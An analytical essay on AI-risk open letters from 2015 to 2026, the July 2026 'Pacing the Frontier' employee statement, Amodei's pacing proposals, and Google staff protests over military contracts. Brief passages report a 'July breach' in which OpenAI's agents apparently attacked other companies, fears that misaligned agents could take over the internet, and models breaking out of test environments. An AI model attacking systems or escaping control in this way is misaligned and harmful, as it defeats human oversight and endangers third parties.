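Hinton left Google before he warned the public about AI. An open letter lets people speak with less personal risk, because each signatory is one name among hundreds or thousands. Between 2015 and 2025, two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, collected signatures for statements about the risks of AI. These campaigns began outside the AI companies, unlike the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 and the employee statement of July 2026.

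### From more research to a ban

| Letter | Request | Signatures | Signatories from AI companies | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico letter, January 2015 | More research on "robust and beneficial" AI | Over 8,000, later 11,251 | DeepMind's founders, Facebook's head of AI research, Nvidia's chief executive | $10 million from Elon Musk for research |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Shared principles for developing AI | Several thousand researchers | No count available | Over a dozen other sets of principles |
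| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | 31,810 | Few from the leading companies | US Senate hearings, but no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Over 350 at launch | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with many senior staff | An international summit in the UK that November |
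| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 1,000 at launch, later 134,015 | Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | No ban by late 2026 |

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. It recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. The letter came out of a conference the institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, and over 70 scientists had signed it by 11 January. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), they included all three founders of DeepMind and about six other Google staff. Within days Musk had promised $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended, according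 to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Eventually 8,000 people signed. When AI Magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor noted that the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care workers as well as AI researchers.

The Future of Life Institute let conference participants help draft the Asilomar principles. It surveyed them beforehand, revised its list in response, and then had small groups discuss the new version at the meeting. About 150 people attended, including Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Alphabet's chairman, Eric Schmidt, according to IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part. Belfield says several thousand AI researchers eventually signed the principles.

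The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, asked for far more. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules, and outside experts would check that they followed them. The letter also repeated an Asilomar principle, that people should plan for advanced AI with care to match its importance. It complained that this was not happening, so six years on the organisers themselves thought the principles had not worked.

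In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went much further than the six-month pause the institute had called for in 2023. It called for a prohibition on AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

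The signature counts are inexact. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives over 50,000 for the pause letter, compared with the institute's own count of 31,810, perhaps because the higher figure includes unchecked names. For the 2025 statement, an earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed a petition elsewhere. None of the organisers seem to have published how many signatories worked at frontier companies, which is the most important figure here.

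### How much to ask for

People differ in how much they are willing to support in public. Nearly everyone who is worried about AI risk can sign a letter with a weak request, so a signature shows only that the signer supports at least that much. A stronger request deters more people, but it reveals more about the views of those who sign.

The two letters of 2023 appeared ten weeks apart but drew different levels of support from people at the leading AI companies. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that few of them had signed the pause letter. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and one Google employee among the signatories when the letter launched. Of the first 50 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 12 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including all three chief executives.

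These executives already knew of the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that year that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). The main change was what the organisers asked for. Altman had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but then signed a statement with no technical detail. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail appealed to executives because they could sign without limiting what they did next.

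Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, deliberately kept the statement short. He told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies, and that a list of 30 policies would have diluted the message.

The comparison is imperfect because the organisers also recruited in different ways. The Center for AI Safety first showed its statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and the statement then spread to staff at the companies. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The pause letter leaked before the institute was ready, and somebody maliciously added false names, so a cautious engineer might have avoided signing it regardless of what it asked for.

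Some found even the extinction statement too strong. Yann LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are among the prominent signatories of a 2015 open letter. LeCun had not signed the extinction statement when it came out, and neither had any of Meta's leaders. CIO Dive also found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face.

The trade-off does not apply to total signatures, since the superintelligence statement makes the strongest demand and has the most signatures. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, lists actors, royals, politicians and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff among its supporters. Prince Harry would give up very little under a ban on superintelligence, whereas an OpenAI researcher would give up a great deal because OpenAI is trying to build it. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign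 to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions signatories at four frontier companies but names none of the companies' chiefs. So a stronger demand mostly deters the people who would have to give something up, and campaigners who want to influence engineers should pay little attention to the total.

Experts who sign a letter also need not agree with its demand. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter and received contributions from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Others thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, or had not read the whole letter. They signed because they wanted somebody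 to slow down, or wanted regulators and the public to pay attention. The sample is small and includes many people from MIT, but it is enough to show that some signatories did not agree with what the letter demanded.

### Making concern respectable

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, says in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he never expected an immediate pause. He explains that many people were anxious about AI but feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make it safe for them to discuss slowing down.

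He thinks it worked, citing Senate hearings and politicians who had become comfortable asking about the subject. Other signatories agreed. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Stuart Russell says that before the letter the world was like someone who had answered a warning from aliens with an out-of-office reply, and that afterwards governments came back to the office and read the message.

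All of these witnesses had supported the letter. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also new, and Hinton resigned soon after the letter, so politicians would surely have held some hearings without it. The letter probably affected what they asked about, because it gave journalists and legislators a specific proposal to argue over, but nobody can say how large that effect was.

Among AI researchers, the evidence is weaker still. In the AI Impacts surveys, support for more safety research hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so two famous letters made no visible difference. Support had probably grown most between 2016 and 2019, a period that includes the Asilomar principles and much of the work that Musk's grants presumably paid for. Perhaps researchers responded better to a modest request from their colleagues than to a dramatic one in the newspapers. This is only a guess, because AI also advanced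 quickly in those years and universities opened several new centres to study its effects.

Tegmark wanted to change what people felt able to say, and a survey of private opinion may miss that effect. The interviews by Field and colleagues are discouraging on this point, because academics still felt pressure to be sceptical more than two years after the two most cited computer scientists in the world had signed the extinction statement. Staff at frontier companies could talk freely, but the statement may not be the reason, since their leaders had been discussing these risks before they signed it.

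### Making shared belief publicly known

The Center for AI Safety had a related aim, which it calls "common knowledge". A widespread belief is not common knowledge if each person who holds it thinks few others do. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", when many shared the concern privately. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

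This effect has the best evidence, since the list of signatories is most of the proof. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Sutskever signed the Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023, and after that nobody could credibly say that all serious AI scientists dismissed the risk of extinction.

So few employees of the leading AI companies signed the pause letter that a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that their staff were not worried. If Struckman and Kupiec's respondents are typical, the letter also misled the public about the people who did sign, because readers would naturally assume that they wanted a pause and feared a catastrophe.

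A list of famous signatories is of limited use to an engineer deciding whether to speak up. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, an engineer who fears her manager's reaction is probably waiting for colleagues on her own team to go first, and she cannot learn what they think from Hinton's signature.

The Future of Life Institute adopted the same aim in 2025, but for a much larger public. It published a poll in which 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone who did not choose the status quo. The 64% is impressive without the 95%, and a sceptical engineer who noticed the difference would have a reason to distrust the institute's other claims.

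### What companies did

No leading company is known to have paused after March 2023. When Albergotti remarked that there obviously hadn't been a pause, Tegmark did not dispute it. A company could have held back without announcing it. One signatory told Struckman and Kupiec he thought the letter had given companies cover to be cautious and that they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know. From outside, an unannounced pause would look like an ordinary gap between training runs, which is presumably why the letter called for a verifiable one. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt or delay training in 2026, more than three years later.

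Six months after the letter, Gary Marcus, a signatory and prominent critic of language models, complained that there had been many photo opportunities and "not enough action". He wrote that no new laws had passed and no major company had agreed to be open about its training data. The institute was more positive and noted that the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, though the EU had been working on that law for years. The letter had a clearer effect at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, but one far removed from the training of AI models. According to the institute, UNESCO used the letter to urge countries to act faster on its ethical principles for AI.

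The first letter had more effect, at least on research funding. Belfield also lists organisations founded in the following years, including an industry partnership on AI, an ethics group at DeepMind, and OpenAI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the letter in January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. Their concern about safety may therefore have helped create a new competitor. In 2023, the institute asked everyone not to build systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

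Musk repeated the pattern in 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI within four months of signing the pause letter. The executives who signed the extinction statement also kept building stronger models. Critics saw this as hypocrisy or marketing. One of the organisers, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that the companies acknowledged massive risks but could not or would not say when or how they might slow down.

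The Future of Life Institute had also offered a more charitable explanation in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), where it said it believed that the companies themselves would like a pause but felt pressure from competitors to continue. If so, an executive can sincerely warn about AI while building it, and should welcome a rule that binds every company. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is hard to square with this explanation, because the bill would have bound its rivals too. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, but nobody could hold Altman to the extinction statement, because signing it did not commit him to supporting any law.

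### Hype, vagueness and present harms

Many critics thought the letters advertised the products they warned about. Meyer wrote that the extinction statement exaggerated the technology's apparent power. When the pause letter faced the same charge, the institute replied that AI systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, and that it might be wrong about how soon they would match people at nearly everything. Later progress supported this reply. By late 2026 models were proving famous mathematical conjectures, and the people who called the warnings hype in 2023 had mostly underestimated how far AI would advance. This progress does not establish that AI will cause a catastrophe.

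The pause letter was also vague, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure. The British professional body BCS, which circulated a rival letter in July 2023, called a pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. The institute had already addressed this concern in its FAQ, arguing that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But it also conceded that the policies it wanted would take longer than six months, so a pause brief enough to limit the risk from competitors left too little time to finish them. The best defence of the pause is that it might have got work on those policies started.

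The 2025 statement had no time limit and no plan for enforcing a ban. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a real ban might require a global authority with dangerous powers. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply is a fair defence of stating a goal first, but it will not satisfy an engineer who accepts the goal and doubts that there is any acceptable way to achieve it.

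The most persistent objection was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In response to the extinction statement, the linguist Emily Bender said that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". Both organisations answered that society should deal with present and future harms together. Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use, and the institute pointed to its support for rules on bias and misleading advertising. Although people can care about both, newspapers and legislators have limited time, and neither reply shows that the letters left them enough for present harms.

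The objection is stronger against the extinction statement than against the pause letter, whose questions about propaganda and lost jobs came before its question about losing control of civilisation. The pause letter even cited a paper that Bender had co-written. Like Bender, many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about misinformation, unemployment and the power of a few large companies. Some researchers signed because of concerns they shared with the critics who called it a letter about science fiction.

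## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

Few people at the leading AI companies signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of their employees signed a statement about controlling the speed of AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included several executives who decide what to train. The count reached 1,224 the next day and reportedly passed 1,300 within a week. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the project, according to a July 2026 report by RYT9, a Thai news site.

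### Tools for slowing down

*Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It warns that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that society might need to buy time. But it says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no way to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

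The signatories did not say what the tools would be. If American and Chinese companies agreed to limit the computing power they use for automated research, each side would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would want to hand over its code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points to a finding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, that might help. If a company reports enough about how it ran a model, someone else can reproduce the model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could presumably rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results matched. This might catch a company that lied about what its computers were doing, though not one that hid a whole data centre. Governments would also have to decide who inspects and, as the OpenAI signatory Geoff Penington noted, how rivals can coordinate a slowdown without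 breaking antitrust law.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some news coverage overstated their request. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story carried by ABC7, said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, a demand that some of them would have refused to sign.

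### How many of the staff signed

On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the statement's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the number of its employees on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
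| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The shares are rough because the employee totals come from LinkedIn, and they can include former employees who never updated their profiles and miss current employees who have none. Google's total of 10,219 also appears to cover only DeepMind, but a search for "Google" would find signatories from the rest of the company too, which is many times larger. DeepMind's true share could therefore be below 1.9%.

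The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for such errors to explain. OpenAI would match Anthropic's 9.8% only if it had about 3,570 employees, roughly a third of its LinkedIn total.

The totals also include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. If half of each company's employees were technical and only they signed, the shares would double to about 20%, 7% and 4%. Senior people seem to have signed at a higher rate than others. The scientific heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed.

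The other 96% did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Ninety more people had signed by the day after the launch. Others may have been on holiday, feared a manager's reaction, or been waiting for colleagues on their team to sign. A few may have wanted a stronger statement. Some signatures may also reflect little conviction, because signing is easy once your chief executive has done it.

The statement had about ten times as many signatures as the 2024 employee letter supporting California's SB 1047. The companies have grown a lot since then, which explains some of the increase. Signing was also safer. In 2024 some employees had to contradict their employer in public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement within a day.

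### Words that many people could sign

Mowshowitz called the statement the most important open letter in years, and thought it said about as much as it could without losing important signatories. He credited the drafters for calling for preparation rather than action, for writing "pace" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and for not spelling out the threat to human existence, so that nobody had to endorse a particular view of it.

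The wording was broad enough for people who disagreed about slowing down to sign it. Dean Ball, who had criticized the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, was working at OpenAI by July 2026. He signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down, though he did not know whether doing so would ever be necessary. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised "accelerationist" followers to fight any permanent pause. Their colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

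Others cared more about process. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted democratic institutions to decide how fast AI advances, and thought the government should first require companies to reveal more about their training and internal use of AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also hoped the companies would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

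Getting Ball and Carroll to sign the same text was an achievement, but a signature on a text they could both accept is limited evidence of what a signer believes. Mowshowitz concludes that many employees of the major companies are "terrified" of what might happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI does sound frightened, since he wrote that humanity must slow the race to survive. But Mowshowitz also praises the statement for being easy to sign without strong beliefs about the danger, so signing it is poor evidence of terror. Still, it is remarkable that over a thousand people accepted a real risk that AI development, their own industry's work, could outrun human control.

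The size of the response also changed some observers' expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, became substantially more optimistic that people would handle AI wisely. He attributed this largely to that day's news but stressed that his probabilities were guesses.

### Too soft

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He started with the opening sentence, which says that AI could bring a dramatically better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the bridge would close immediately, and it would look bad if the engineers began a joint statement with how much the bridge could improve people's commutes.

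Soares thought the phrase "address emerging risks" misled the public, because an ordinary reader would think of models that break out of a test environment, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He also objected to the mention of security measures, which he considers futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

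Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, including that the first sentence was weak, and he preferred Soares's version of the later clause. But he thought many signatories would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop", and that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. The two also disagreed about the description of the request as "building on work already underway" to monitor new models. Soares took this as a pretence that the companies had things under control, while Mowshowitz took it as a way to persuade the White House to accept the idea.

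Whether the soft wording was worth it depends on how politicians use such statements. If they mostly notice who signed, a milder sentence is better if it brings in several hundred more people. If they read the text and believe it, they will underestimate how worried some of the signatories are. The website partially solved this by letting people add personal comments, so Gao could say what was missing from the shared text. But only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories, about one in fifteen, added a comment.

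### Too convenient

Other critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit. Dario Amodei acknowledged in a September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to the disadvantage of smaller competitors. That month David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

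Karpf (2026) gave a more careful version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the industry should regulate itself.

A speed limit for everyone could suit the leading company and its employees who own shares, because rivals would find it harder to catch up. But Karpf's argument has less force against the July statement than against a company's voluntary plan, since the signatories asked a government to act. Sincere and self-interested people could both make that request, so it does not show their motives on its own. The details of a law would be better evidence. A limit on only the most powerful models would mainly burden companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, while an expensive licence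 for every developer would protect them from new competitors.

### The government's response

The Trump administration was already intervening in the release of frontier models when the statement appeared. Nolan describes two months in which the administration restricted and selectively released these models with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

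On 3 August the White House invited AI companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Officials are unlikely to have written the framework in the six days after the statement, so the employees probably did not prompt it. On 5 August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

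Trump responded more publicly on 29 September by publishing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

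The signatories had asked for an international effort, and the closest thing to one was an agreement with China. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline lets one government warn another after something has gone wrong, and audits could eventually help verify a slowdown, but neither gives anyone the power to control how fast AI advances, which is what the signatories wanted.

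One reader of thezvi had predicted a weak response. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, but this one was aimed at a government that did not want to give international bodies control over a key military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such statements very useful because officials know they cannot judge which risks matter, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Both may be right, because such a signal only helps an official who already wants to act. The policy analyst Tim Fist noted as a further obstacle that the statement contained neither specific measures nor conclusive evidence to persuade lawmakers.

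### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

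Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were worth studying, and believed that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation for not supporting the earlier letter, though extra time in 2023 could also have gone into writing laws.

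His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
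3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Karpf reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes a mixed reaction among policymakers around the world.

By the time of Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and he wanted legislation. He proposed that companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and that government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable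 model to help develop the next one.

### What a six-week delay is worth

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with news from the second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its estimates for the waiting periods assume that the company keeps to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

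| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days, about 6% of its length, probably mainly because Anthropic's other research continued. Its staff could spend those weeks improving their methods, so the postponed run would start from a better design and recover most of the lost time. A waiting period is more effective because it applies to every new model and stops the company from using its best model as a research assistant. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is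 slightly too low.

Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Other companies keep working during a delay, so Anthropic can lose much of its lead while the date when the world first faces dangerous AI hardly changes. Amodei also wanted to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. If that work prevented a theft, its value would depend little on the 2–3 days.

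The deeper disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei, who opposes a pause, believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that this would take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China is not nearly that long, he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, and it resembles what Soares said about the first sentence of the employees' statement.

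### Who persuaded whom

Employee petitions normally put pressure on managers, but many managers signed this one. The staff may have persuaded their leaders, the leaders may have made it safe for staff to say what they already thought, or the same events may have alarmed both.

There is good evidence that leaders gave staff permission to sign. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and OpenAI helped with the statement's wording. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where chief executive Dario Amodei and several co-founders also signed. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its share might have been the highest even if Amodei had stayed silent.

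The timing also suggests that shared events were the cause. Axios reported that Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, so the petition does not seem to have caused the pause. The two reasons Amodei gave in September, faster progress and the breach, were both visible to his staff. He did not mention pressure from employees, though a chief executive might leave that out even if it mattered.

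Musk's companies offer a rough comparison. thezvi noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing from the statement. Musk nevertheless welcomed Amodei's call in September, and xAI signed the White House accord, so a company's leader can evidently support pacing without a visible campaign by the staff. But stating support takes little effort, and Anthropic, where the most employees signed, went further by admitting evaluators and delaying a model. Staff influence could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that Anthropic's founders were worried about AI from the start.

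The best candidate for direct influence is a single resignation. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei published his first essay within five days. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Even so, a company would probably need more than five days to work out a three-step plan and decide to admit outside evaluators. The resignation is therefore more likely to have affected when Amodei published than what he proposed. (Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it, but Coxon said that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, which would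 be an odd thing for the company to arrange.)

Employees may also have influenced their leaders earlier and less visibly. In his November essay, Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and his account makes Anthropic look good. But if it is even partly true, the executives who signed in July had spent years adapting to the people they wanted to hire, so any account of who persuaded whom should include those years as well as that summer.

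Shared events and permission from company leaders probably explain most of the signatures. Anthropic would probably have called for slower development without the statement, since it had nearly done so in June. The employees contributed by showing that people at rival companies would support the same request, which no chief executive could have shown alone. That may have mattered more at OpenAI, which in 2024 had opposed a bill that some of its staff supported. But the breach alone might have changed OpenAI's position.

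## Employee protests against military and other contracts

Most protests by technology workers have had little to do with catastrophic risk. Staff have objected to drone surveillance, censorship, sexual harassment, and sales to armies and immigration agencies. But these campaigns are the best record of technology workers changing company decisions, because staff usually asked their own employer for something specific and the employer visibly agreed or refused. Google is the most useful case because its staff won a dispute about military work in 2018 and lost a very similar one in 2026.

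### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage, which could have improved the targeting of strikes. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it. According to a study summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Google workers had leaked information about the contract to the media, and they signed an open letter against it after the story came out.

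*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (The Washington Times, 2018). They warned that the work would irreparably damage Google's image.

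Managers resisted at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, according to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. A spokesman said that most people had signed before the company could explain the situation, and Google later called the work "non-offensive". Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over it by mid-May. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles.

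Staff got less than they had asked for. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Google's principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The company could still sell the military anything else.

Maven is nevertheless unusually good evidence that staff changed a decision. Google's managers had defended the contract in public, but they gave it up about two months after the letter became news. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Since other technology companies were willing to do it, Google's staff are more likely to have been the reason it withdrew. It also means the protest made little difference to the Pentagon, which lost a supplier but kept the programme.

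### How long the win lasted

The protest soon appeared to affect a much larger contract. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing project. Turner attributes the withdrawal to the new principles. Google might have lost the bid even if it had stayed in.

The written pledge lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis co-authored a post announcing revised principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that a promise to weigh things up later is not a commitment, because a commitment is supposed to hold even when breaking it looks worthwhile. He has a point, but the old principles had a more basic weakness, which was that managers could rewrite them without asking anyone because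 they were company policy.

Google's reputation for backing out lasted longer than its pledge. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and they worried it might do the same again. The 2018 protest was therefore still having some effect eight years later, though not enough to stop Google from signing a deal for classified military work in April 2026.

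### Other campaigns of 2018

Maven was one of several disputes that year. In August Google's staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China, and wrote another open letter. Belfield reports that two employees who circulated it complained that objecting to one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google cancelled Dragonfly, and Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* counts this among the workers' successes. The cause of the cancellation is less clear than with Maven, where managers openly defended the contract before they gave way.

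The November walkout was far larger, with about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopping work for a day to protest sexual harassment and misconduct. According to Belfield, the walkout helped end "forced arbitration", which required employees to settle disputes with the company privately instead of in court. Google ended it for full-time workers, so the contractors who had walked out gained less.

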